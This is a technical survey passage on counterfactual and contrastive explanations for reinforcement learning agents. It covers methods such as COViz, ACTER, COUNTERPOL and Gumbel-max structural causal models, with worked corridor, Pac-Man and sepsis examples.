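Suppose a goal worth 10 lies five steps along a corridor, each step costs 1, and rewards are not discounted. The agent walks straight to the goal, so its return is 10 − 5 = 5. To explain why it didn't go the other way, an experimenter puts the agent back at the start, forces it to take one step away from the goal, and then returns control to it. The agent turns around and reaches the goal in six more steps, for a total of seven steps and a return of 3. If the experimenter forces three steps away instead, the agent needs eight more to reach the goal, and the return is −1.

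The agent's choice was worth 2 points in the first comparison and 6 in the second. Both figures are correct, but forcing one step measures the effect of a mistake that the agent can correct immediately, while forcing three steps measures the effect of a longer plan.

The result also depends on which policy the agent follows after the alternative action. The questioner might have in mind a route round the back that takes nine more steps after the first step away. But the agent might instead follow a policy that stands still in unfamiliar places, as some of Witty and colleagues' Amidar agents did, until the episode ends after 20 steps.

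| Forced steps away | What happens next | Total steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent walks to the goal | 5 | 5 |
| One | The agent turns round | 7 | 3 |
| Three | The agent turns round | 11 | −1 |
| One | The questioner's longer route | 10 | 0 |
| One | A policy that stands still | 20 | −20 |

The same forced step gives 3, 0 or −20. An answer to "why not the other way?" is therefore incomplete unless it states the continuing policy. Writing $\pi_c$ for that policy, the quantity that the experiment estimates is

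$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s,\, do(a),\, \text{then } \pi_c] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s,\, do(a'),\, \text{then } \pi_c]$$

If the agent follows its own policy $\pi$ after either action, the difference in expected return between the chosen action $a$ and the alternative $a'$ in state $s$ is $Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')$. When chance affects the outcome, the experimenter has to average many runs of each action or hold the random events fixed.

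### COViz

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which shows the outcomes of the chosen action and an alternative together in a video. The agents drive on a simulated motorway and can change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. At each step, COViz forces the agent's second-best action, follows the agent's policy for seven more steps, and then restores the simulator to its state before the forced action. The viewer sees the real car and a red rectangle that moves away from it to show where the car would have gone.

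Since this produces a pair of courses for every moment of every drive, COViz can also select the most important moments. It ranks a state $s_i$ by how much the two courses differ in value at the end:

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \left| V(s^{\text{chosen}}_{i+k}) - V(s^{\text{alternative}}_{i+k}) \right|$$

$V(s)$ is the agent's estimate of its return from state $s$ onwards, and $k$ is the length of the courses. In the corridor, with $k = 3$ and accurate estimates, one course ends two steps from the goal and the other four steps from it. The values of these end states are 8 and 6, so the importance is 2, the same as the difference in return. The two match only because both courses collect the same total reward along the way. The measure leaves out those rewards. Amitai and colleagues rewarded their agents for changing lanes, so a forced lane change could earn a reward but have an importance near zero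 if the car ended up in much the same position.

Amitai and colleagues first tried picking the states where the agent's action-values differed most. In those states the agent had a strong incentive to undo the alternative action it had been forced to take, so the two courses of action were almost identical. They note that single deviations are often negligible or easily reversed, and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. They chose the second-best action as the alternative, assuming it would be the most relevant, but a viewer may have a different one in mind.

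These comparisons need little testing by computer because the simulator runs the real agent. Amitai and colleagues tested COViz with people, who understood the agents best when they saw it together with a breakdown of the expected rewards.

### Turning a question into a policy

People often ask about plans. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, use a gridworld in which an agent travels from the bottom left to the top right past traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method turns the second route into a policy by adding a preference for it to the agent's own action-values:

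$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ holds the values that the agent learned. The method learns $Q_I$ in simulation, from a bonus for each action $a_f$ that follows the user's plan:

$$R_I(s_i, a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\, e^{-(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma)^2}\, \big[R(s_i,a_f) - R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon)$$

$a_t$ is the agent's own action, $\gamma_f$ and $\gamma$ are the discount factors for the plan and the agent, and $\epsilon$ is a small surplus that makes the plan preferable. The exponential term shrinks the bonus as the distance $d$ from the original state $s_t$ grows. At a distance of $\sigma$, 37% of the bonus remains, and at $3\sigma$ about 0.01% remains, so the agent gradually returns to its learned policy.

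The formula can't be right as printed. If the planned action earns less than the agent's, the bracket is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty. The bracket also compares only immediate rewards. In the corridor, a step in either direction has a reward of −1, so the bonus would be zero and the agent would walk to the goal as before. Van der Waa and colleagues say they want to make the planned action worth more than the agent's own. At the start of the corridor, the action-values differ by 2, so this takes a bonus of just over 2.

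They argue that adding values is better than forcing the agent to follow the plan exactly, because the agent can depart from the plan when this lets it follow more of the plan later, and because the simulation then reflects how the agent selects actions. The drawback is that the alternative mixes the user's plan with the agent's own policy, in proportions that depend on $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$.

The method then simulates both policies and uses classifiers to translate states and results into phrases such as "next to the monster" or "in a trap". It removes the consequences that both policies share and puts the rest into a template sentence, which keeps the answer short. However, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* that people generally did better with a complete description of a policy than with a contrastive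 one of the same size.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step when the environment has random events. At the Pac-Man junction, the ghost catches the character 70% of the time after a right turn, so the simulation would end in a lost life. If the probability were 40%, the simulation would end with the pill, and the explanation would leave out the danger. Averaging over many runs would avoid this omission.

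Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey of 82 people, in which participants preferred explanations of whole policies to explanations of single actions. The study did not include a computational benchmark of the method.

### TalkToAgent

A user of van der Waa and colleagues' method has to express the question as rules. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this from a question in everyday language. The agent in the paper controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and must keep the lower two tanks at set levels. The language model identifies the type of question, fills in details such as the time and the voltage, and calls the matching analysis. The model then describes the resulting graphs in response to a second prompt.

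TalkToAgent can simulate three kinds of alternative. It can hold a pump at a given voltage for a period. It can write a new control program, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off. It can also make the agent's behaviour more "conservative" or "aggressive", by changing the recorded actions $a_t$ into new ones:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

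With $\alpha = 0.3$, each voltage moves only 30% of the way to the one the agent chose, and with $\alpha$ above 1 it overshoots. Because the formula uses recorded actions, the pumps don't respond to the altered water levels until the period ends and the agent takes over again. The result therefore shows the effect of smoothing this particular sequence of voltages, and a cautious controller that responded to the water levels might do better.

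Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions, 50 about alternatives and the rest about important inputs and expected outcomes. GPT-4.1 identified the right kind of question 97.5% of the time with examples in the prompt and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% and 85.0%. GPT-4.1 also filled in the details correctly every time. Most of the mistakes involved questions about behaviour, such as a request to "keep the same action", which fits more than one category. If all of GPT-4.1's mistakes fell among the 20 behaviour questions, its accuracy on them was closer to 90%.

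Writing new control programs is more error-prone. In tests on ten requests, each repeated seven times, the model had up to ten attempts to produce a working program. A second prompt checked whether the program did what the user wanted, and a third suggested corrections. Adding the corrections clearly reduced the number of attempts and failures.

These tests measure whether TalkToAgent runs the simulation the user asked for. Kim and colleagues judged the written explanations only by reading examples. In one example, the user asks about doing the opposite of what the agent did, because the water level in one tank had first moved the wrong way. The simulation shows that the opposite voltages fix this but make the same problem worse in the other tank. This is useful to an engineer, but it describes how the tanks are connected and would be true with any controller.

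### Which rewards make the difference

Two courses can differ in many ways, and a list of events doesn't show which differences matter for the reward. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) train an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. One predictor might cover the goal and another the stairs that a robot could fall down. The predictor for source $c$ learns from the agent's experience during training:

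$$U_c(s_t, a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Because the method uses absolute values, a penalty counts as a strong influence rather than a negative one. When a user asks "why not up?", a simulator runs the agent's policy twice, once from the agent's own choice and once after a forced move up. The method averages each predictor over the states on each path and lists the sources whose averages differ clearly between the two. A typical answer is that the path down passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles.

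For a source of penalties, the maximum in the formula picks the next action that leads most strongly towards the penalty. The prediction is therefore for a policy that heads for the stairs afterwards, whereas the agent avoids them. The predictor's output is high anywhere near the stairs, even if the agent would pass them safely every time. It can show that a route runs close to danger, but not how often this agent would get hurt there.

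Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors matched the agent in a gridworld. They added up the predictors for rewards, subtracted those for penalties, and picked the action with the highest total. That action matched the agent's 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the predictors' outputs matched it 76% of the time. Where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, the totals matched the agent's action 83% of the time. So in about a quarter of all cases, the predictors favoured an action the agent did not take, and an explanation based on them could mislead there.

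They also tested 15 predictors in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and makes tools to reach a diamond. Over nine runs, the combined predictors differed from the agent's own value estimates by an average of 3.1%. The two should match closely if the predictors learn from the same play as the agent, because under a fixed policy the expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards from each source. The result shows that the networks learned accurately on this map, but not that any one source was responsible for a particular choice.

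### Searching for a better course

A developer investigating a crash may not have an alternative in mind. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) takes the last $k$ actions before a failure, such as a collision, and searches for similar action sequences that would have prevented it. It uses the same kind of evolutionary search as the later versions of RACCER. A sequence is valid only if it avoids the failure under the same random events, such as the same behaviour by other cars. Among valid sequences, ACTER favours those that make few and small changes, make them late in the sequence, and would also prevent the failure under other random events.

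On the simulated motorway, an agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 drives. ACTER searched for changes to the last five actions that would have avoided each crash, and found them in 89% of cases. Gajcin and Dusparic compared it with five methods that pick one important moment and try random actions there. The best of these, which picks the moment when the agent is least certain, succeeded in 53% of cases. ACTER did better partly because it can change several actions, while the other methods can change only one. It changed 1.5 of the five on average. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are only 3,125 possible sequences, so an experimenter could try them all to find out whether the remaining 11% of crashes were avoidable.

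ACTER's sequences prevented the crash in 85% of simulations with other random events, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. In the tomato simulator, ACTER prevented all 62 plant deaths. Gajcin and Dusparic write that its sequences were the most robust to changed conditions in both tasks, but their table lists a score of 0.0 for every method in the tomato simulator. Taken literally, that score means the new sequences never saved the plant in different weather, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that harvesting earlier was often sufficient. In a study with 60 people, ACTER's explanations raised participants' confidence but did not help them identify or correct failures.

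Insulin doses and engine thrust can take any value in a range, so counting changed actions is not very informative. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the relative size of each change and look for the closest sequence with a higher return:

$$\min_{\tau'} \; \sum_{t} \frac{|a'_t - a_t|}{\delta + |a_t|} \quad \text{such that} \quad G(\tau') > G(\tau)$$

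$\tau$ is the recorded course, $\tau'$ is the alternative, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In one example, an agent gives a simulated diabetes patient insulin every three minutes for an hour and earns a return of 12.8. An alternative course at a total distance of 1.13 earns 13.7. Over about 20 doses, the average change is less than 6% per dose. The alternative also follows a fixed rule to give 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. A doctor could impose such a rule, and the search would then adjust only the other doses.

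Dong and colleagues train a new policy instead of searching separately for each recorded course. They train it to earn a high return, with a penalty at the end of each episode for its distance from the recorded actions. This favors a higher return than the recorded one but doesn't guarantee it. They tested the policy on the diabetes simulator and on Lunar Lander with continuous thrust. It found a better alternative in "over 50–80%" of test cases, according to Dong's summary for AIhub, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025). The policy had several attempts at each case, and some could have succeeded by luck. Dong and colleagues therefore compared it with several reruns of the original policy, but the summary doesn't include how often those reruns did better than the recorded course.

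Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, apply the same idea to a whole policy. Their method, COUNTERPOL, takes a policy $\pi_0$ and a target return, and looks for the smallest change to the policy that would reach the target:

$$\min_{\pi} \; |J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}| + k\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

$J_\pi$ is the expected return of the new policy, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its action probabilities are from the original ones. The target can be set below the current return to show what would make the agent worse. In the corridor, a target of 3 requires an average of seven steps. If the agent steps towards the goal with probability $p$ and away from it otherwise, it needs $5/(2p-1)$ steps on average in a long corridor, so $p = 6/7$, which means that an agent that goes the wrong way one time in seven would have an expected return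 of 3.

The search may fail to reach its target if it has to stay close to the original policy $\pi_0$. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace $\pi_0$ with the current policy after every few updates. Each stretch of the search then stays close to the policy it started from, but the total distance is not limited, so the final change may be much larger than necessary. With a high target, the procedure is much like ordinary training, and they derive a link to training methods that limit the size of each update. They report that COUNTERPOL reliably reached its targets in five Gym environments.

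ACTER, COUNTERPOL and the method of Dong and colleagues show how things could have gone differently, but they don't explain why the agent acted as it did. ACTER, for example, doesn't use the agent's policy during its five moves.

### A better outcome may not be the reason

The main objection to comparing outcomes is that an agent may take the better action for some reason other than its outcome. A COViz video of the two moves at the junction would look the same for the always-left agent as for the one that avoids ghosts. Amitai and colleagues accept that their method "does not explicitly answer the original 'why' question", although they expect viewers to infer the agent's preferences from it.

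Training favours actions with good outcomes, so an agent that kept losing lives on the right became less likely to go right. Those losses helped to cause its present policy. But training also favours any shortcut that produces good outcomes, and the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle scored well too. A danger that the agent never encountered in training cannot have shaped its policy, even if the simulator reveals it.

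Some agents estimate the value of every action and take the one with the highest estimate. For these agents, "it turned left because it estimated a higher return on the left" correctly describes how the choice was made, even if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the always-left agent estimates 1.9 for left and 0.5 for right. The simulator gives −29 for right, so both comparisons favour left, but the agent's estimate does not reflect the danger. If the experimenter deletes the ghost, the true value of right rises to 8.1. If the agent's estimate for right stays at 0.5, the ghost had no influence on that estimate.

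Many agents don't choose in this way. In actor-critic methods, one network picks the actions, and another estimates values to guide the first during training. After training, deleting the second network would not change the agent's actions. The tank controller in *TalkToAgent* and Alabdulkarim and colleagues' gridworld agent are both actor-critic agents. Their value estimates are evidence of what training encouraged, but the agents don't use them to choose actions.

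Value estimates also depend on what the agent is assumed to do next. Q-learning, a common training method, moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, as Saulières describes. The value for "right" is therefore an estimate of the return from going right and then taking whichever actions the agent rates most highly. It doesn't measure the return from going right and then waiting for the ghost to leave, which may be what the person asking wanted the agent to do. The estimates are also least reliable for actions that the agent has rarely tried, which are often the ones people ask about.

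Even when the estimates do determine the choice, they don't explain why one estimate is higher than another. Alabdulkarim and colleagues point out that an action-value compresses everything the agent expects into a single number. An agent can instead have a separate output for each source of reward and choose by their sum, as Amitai and colleagues' driving agents do. Because the agent uses these outputs to choose, they can show that an expected lane-change reward made the difference. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) breaks the estimates down by future states, and subtracts the states expected after the second-best action from those expected after the best. In small tasks, the agent's action-values could be recovered from these expectations, which is a good check that the two agree. The contrasts were less clear for a neural network that learned to drive a simulated taxi.

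None of these breakdowns shows which features of the current state produced the estimates. To find out, the experimenter has to change the state, as in the experiment that deletes the ghost. For example, if a forced lane change ends in a collision, the experimenter can remove the other car and let the agent choose again. If the agent still stays in its lane, the risk of a collision was not necessary for its decision, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons.

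## Replaying the same luck with a different action

The expected return of −29 for a right turn at the Pac-Man junction is an average over all the ways the game could go from there. It does not describe the recorded game, in which the ghost wandered into the side passage. If the ghost ignores the character's moves, the character would have reached the pill by going right in that game.

Most of the comparisons in the previous section restart the simulator from the actual state with new random events, so they estimate each action's average outcome, which is the right number for deciding how an agent should act in future. But someone investigating an accident wants to know whether another action would have prevented it, and that depends on the random events that actually occurred.

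ACTER could repeat the same random events because it ran in a simulator. A hospital can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions, so researchers have to infer the random events from the record. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows how to do this for any Markov decision process with a finite number of states.

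### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals starts from a structural equation for the next state:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

The noise $U_t$ stands for everything that affects the next state apart from the current state and the action. The first step, abduction, infers the noise from what happened by ruling out every value that would have led to a different next state. The remaining values keep their relative probabilities. The second step, action, replaces $A_t$ with the alternative. The third, prediction, evaluates the equation again with the remaining noise values. For a longer recording, the procedure goes through the time steps in order, predicting each next state from the state the replay has reached.

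A fresh simulation skips abduction and draws new noise. At the junction, the noise is the ghost's choice of route, which we can read exactly from the recording. Usually, though, many noise values are consistent with a recording, so the replay gives a probability rather than a single outcome.

The procedure needs the equation $f$, but a Markov decision process specifies only the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and many equations produce the same probabilities.

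### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag chose this equation:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s'} \big\{ \log P(s' \mid S_t, A_t) + G_{s'} \big\}$$

Each possible next state $s'$ has a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random bonus $G_{s'}$, and the state with the highest score comes next. The bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which a program can sample by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing $-\log(-\log u)$. With this distribution, the chance that a state has the highest score is exactly its probability. To replay a step, the experimenter can draw many sets of bonuses, keep those that produce the recorded next state under the original action, and add them to the log probabilities for the alternative action.

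The model has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the action taken and $p'_i$ its probability under the alternative. If outcome $i$ happened, the replay can end in another outcome $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

The bonuses stay the same in the replay, so $j$ can overtake $i$ only if the new action multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than it does the probability of $i$.

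Other equations lack this property. A common way to sample an outcome is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, one per outcome, and see where a uniform random number falls. In Oberst and Sontag's example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. Outcome 2 happened, so if the stretches are in numerical order, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same number gives outcome 3 under the alternative. Stability rules this out, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. If the stretch for outcome 4 comes before the one for outcome 3, the replay gives outcome 4, which stability allows. A simulator that samples this way can therefore produce odd results even when it reuses its stored random numbers.

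### One failure, three answers

Suppose action $a$ succeeds with probability 0.6 and action $b$ with probability 0.8. The agent took $a$ and failed. Would $b$ have succeeded?

When there are two outcomes, only the difference between their bonuses matters, and we can convert it to a number $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $a$ fails if $u$ is below 0.4, and $b$ fails if $u$ is below 0.2. Since $a$ failed, $u$ was below 0.4, and $b$ would also have failed in half of that range. Under the Gumbel-max model, $b$ would therefore have had a 0.5 chance of succeeding this time.

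If each action has its own independent noise, the failure of $a$ gives no information about $b$, and the answer is 0.8. In a third model, $b$ succeeds in every situation where $a$ fails, so the answer is 1. This could happen if the actions were antibiotics that kill different bacteria. The table shows how 100 situations divide under each model.

| Model | Both succeed | Only $a$ succeeds | Only $b$ succeeds | Both fail | Chance that $b$ would have succeeded |
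|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| Independent noise | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 32/40 = 0.8 |
| $b$ succeeds wherever $a$ fails | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40/40 = 1 |

In every row, $a$ succeeds 60 times and $b$ 80 times. These totals also limit the possible answers. At most 60 of $b$'s 80 successes can fall in situations where $a$ succeeds too, so at least 20 fall among the 40 situations where $a$ fails. At most, all 40 do. Dividing by 40 gives

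$$\frac{0.8 - 0.6}{0.4} = 0.5 \;\le\; P(b \text{ would have succeeded} \mid a \text{ failed}) \;\le\; \frac{0.4}{0.4} = 1$$

More data would not narrow this range. Nobody can take both actions in the same situation, and the three models predict the same results for every experiment that tries one action at a time. Choosing between them requires knowing how the outcomes come about, such as which bacteria each drug kills.

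Oberst and Sontag prove that, with two outcomes, stability implies an older assumption called monotonicity, which is why the Gumbel-max answer is at the bottom of the range. Here monotonicity means that $a$ never succeeds where $b$ would fail, as in the first row of the table. Tian and Pearl (2013) showed in *Probabilities of Causation* that estimates based on monotonicity are still valid lower bounds without that assumption. Oberst and Sontag mention medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the doctor's error. An investigator who used the Gumbel-max model there would be making the assumption least favourable to the claimant.

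### A sepsis policy that ignored blood sugar

Oberst and Sontag used replays to check a treatment policy in a simple sepsis simulator, which tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose and offers three treatments. A patient goes home once all four readings are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more readings are abnormal at once. The researchers recorded 1,000 patients under a good policy, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. Two standard methods estimated from the records that the new policy was better than the old one, but it was much worse when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

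The replays were also too optimistic on average, since they used the same transition probabilities learned from the incomplete records. But they made predictions about individual patients, which a doctor could check. For about 10% of the patients, the record ended in death but most of the five replays under the new policy ended in discharge. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays showed the patient going home. A doctor with the full chart would notice the low glucose, which the policy had not accounted for.

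Each replay matches the record until the two policies choose differently, which makes it easier to review than a fresh simulation that diverges by chance from the first step. But the experiment doesn't test the Gumbel-max equation, because the error was in the transition probabilities and would probably have shown up with another equation too.

### The best sequence with at most $k$ changes

Replays can also be used to search for a better course of action. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the alternative that would have earned the highest expected return while changing at most $k$ of the recorded actions. They use the Gumbel-max model to compute the replayed transition probabilities $P_{\tau,t}$ for a recording $\tau$, and then work backwards from the last step. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best expected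 total reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with $c$ changes left. With $t = T - r$ for the current step of a recording of length $T$,

$$h(s,r,c) = \max \begin{cases} R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'} P_{\tau,t}(s' \mid s,a_t)\, h(s',r-1,c) \\[4pt] \max_{a \neq a_t} \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_{\tau,t}(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s',r-1,c-1) \Big] \end{cases}$$

The first line keeps the recorded action $a_t$ and leaves the remaining changes for later steps. The second uses one change to switch to the best alternative. When no changes are left, only the first line applies. This method, dynamic programming, avoids trying every combination of changes. It produces a policy rather than a fixed list of actions because the noise is only partly known, so the best change may depend on how the replay unfolds.

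Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to synthetic data and real data from cognitive behavioural therapy, and concluded that its explanations can give useful insight into such decisions. With real patients, nobody can check whether a suggested change would have helped. The limit on changes can also be misleading. Kazemi and colleagues later pointed out that a replay may reach states where repeating the recorded action no longer makes sense, yet the method counts repeating it as no change.

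Blood pressure and similar measurements can take any value in a range. For such states, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, use equations in which each next state corresponds to exactly one noise value. The recording then reveals the noise completely, and the replayed state is

$$s' = f\big(s, a, f^{-1}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

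where $f^{-1}$ recovers the noise from the recorded transition. For example, suppose a model predicts a blood pressure of 80 after one drug and 90 after another, and the patient received the first and had a reading of 75. If the noise is simply added to the prediction, it was −5, and the second drug would have given 85.

The replay has only one possible result because the equation is assumed to have a particular form. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez note that when the noise has several dimensions, two equations of this kind can fit unlimited data equally well and still give different counterfactual answers. In their experiments they use a narrower class in which each measurement has its own noise term, and prove that any two models in this class with the same transition probabilities agree on every counterfactual. The proof does not apply if the true system falls outside this class.

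Finding the best changes is also harder with continuous states. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. They use A\*, a search algorithm that skips sequences that cannot beat the best alternatives. It is guaranteed to find the optimum if similar states lead to similar results, and they report that it was efficient on real intensive-care data.

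### Bounds instead of one assumed model

The calculation for $a$ and $b$ extends to whole Markov decision processes. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute bounds on every replayed transition. In principle, this means considering every way of assigning a next state to each pair of state and action, as the four middle columns of the table do for one state with two actions. A 4 by 4 grid with four moves already has $16^{64}$ such assignments. Lally and colleagues prove that the bounds reduce to short formulas. If $p$ is the probability of the recorded transition and $q$ that of the alternative one, the bounds without further assumptions are

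$$\max\left(0, \frac{q - (1-p)}{p}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.8$, these give 0.5 and 1 again.

Wide bounds soon become useless when they accumulate over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. One is stability, applied only to the recorded transition. The other is monotonicity, which they define differently from Pearl: seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the replay, and a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely. These assumptions narrow the range for $b$ to between 0.5 and 0.8. They also exclude the third model, which would be a mistake for the two antibiotics. Lally and colleagues suggest dropping the assumptions where an expert considers them implausible.

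They then look for a policy with the best worst-case return within the bounds, and compare it with the policy that would be best if the Gumbel-max model were true. The returns in the table are averages over 100 recorded paths, and the bound widths are averages over 20. In GridWorld, a lower $p$ means a less predictable environment.

| Environment | Average width of the bounds | Worst-case return, robust policy | Worst-case return, Gumbel-max policy |
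|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, $p = 0.9$ | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, $p = 0.4$ | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy is bound to score highest because it maximises the quantity in the table, so the size of the gap is more informative than the ranking. In the sepsis simulator, a recommendation based on the Gumbel-max model could turn out badly if the true equation were different. The widths also show that a recording gives little information about an alternative action in the less predictable GridWorld.

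As another check, Lally and colleagues averaged their replays over many recordings and confirmed that the bounds contained the true average return of the new policy. The Gumbel-max model passed a similar check. But any equation with the right transition probabilities would pass, including all three in the table for $a$ and $b$, since $b$ succeeds 80% of the time overall in each. So the check can catch calculation errors but can't show which equation is correct.

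The formulas also assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows for the error in estimating them from data. In GridWorld, a better policy had a true return of 333. The average bounds on its return were 183 and 398 with probabilities estimated from 10,000 simulated paths, and 241 and 389 with a million paths. Exact probabilities would have given 249 and 387.

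They use these bounds to find the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen expected return under every compatible model. In one GridWorld recording, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action was enough to avoid the fire in most replays, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% did. The explanation therefore depends on whether the questioner wanted the agent to avoid the fire or reach the goal. Plans found with the Gumbel-max model often had fewer changes than those found with the exact bounds, partly because a plan usually needs more changes to work under every model than under a single one.

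### When the recording stops mattering

In the Gumbel-max model, a recording can lose all influence on the replay. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens when the recorded step and the replayed step have no possible next state in common. The recording gives information only about the bonuses of states that could have come next in reality, so the replayed probabilities are the same as in a fresh simulation.

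This is a serious problem at the Pac-Man junction. If the whole board is the state, no board can follow both a left turn and a right turn, because the character ends up in a different place. Observing that the ghost wandered off therefore doesn't change the model's estimate, which stays at the usual 70% chance of losing a life. Lally and colleagues' formulas don't help either. The ghost wanders off with probability 0.3 whichever way the character turns, so with $p = q = 0.3$ the bounds are 0 and 1. We could tell that going right would have reached the pill only because we assumed that the ghost's moves have their own noise, which the character's turn does not affect. In a game with many moving objects, such an assumption can matter more than the choice of the Gumbel distribution.

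Kazemi and colleagues solve this by removing actions that take the replay too far from the recording. Under their rule, the possible next states of the replay and the recording must overlap at least once within $k$ steps. A small $k$ keeps the replay close to what happened. In a gridworld where the agent had fallen into a trap, no replay did better than the recording until $k$ reached 7. In the sepsis simulator, $k = 3$ was enough for the best result when the recorded treatment was poor but not fatal. Replays of a fatal treatment needed a larger $k$.

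The rule can also exclude good advice. In a simulated epidemic that began with one infected person, the recorded policy never vaccinated anyone. In the best replay without the rule, vaccinating that person at the first step ended the epidemic. Kazemi and colleagues regard such a result as no longer tailored to the recording, but a health official would probably still want to know it.

### Language-model agents

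A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. The Gumbel-max formula applies directly, with tokens in place of states. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses it to infer the noise behind an existing sentence and generate the sentence the model would have produced after an intervention on its internal workings. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends this to an agent that controls an external system. It treats the agent and its environment as one structural causal model, edits the user's request, and replays the agent's actions, the environment's feedback and the agent's final report.

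Replaying each token's noise does not guarantee a similar meaning. Once two sentences diverge, the noise that selected the fifth token of one may push the other towards an unrelated topic, much as a Gumbel-max replay drifts away from a recorded path. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) therefore works with broader categories of action, which another language model or an expert can define. In two writing tasks and a text game about social decisions, this made the replayed actions more consistent in meaning with the originals than token-level replay did. The method also needs no access to the model's internals. But a consistent replay may still be inaccurate, since the agent might well have done something quite different if the request had been altered.

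### Replaying the agent's own randomness

Most of the methods above replay the environment's luck and choose the actions themselves. Tsirtsis and colleagues make this distinction between their work and research that explains an agent's choices. Like COViz, these methods cannot distinguish the always-left agent from the ghost-avoiding one. They add a way to separate a bad decision from bad luck. For instance, if the agent took $b$ and failed, the failure is not evidence that $a$ was the better choice.

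To explain the agent, one can apply the same three steps to its policy. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which deals mainly with sharing responsibility among several agents, writes the choice of action as a Gumbel-max equation too:

$$A_t = \arg\max_{a} \big\{ \log \pi(a \mid I_t) + G_a \big\}$$

Here $I_t$ is the information the agent has at that moment. The experimenter can infer the agent's noise from the action it took, change the state and recompute the action. A deterministic policy has no noise to infer, so a single run on the altered state is enough.

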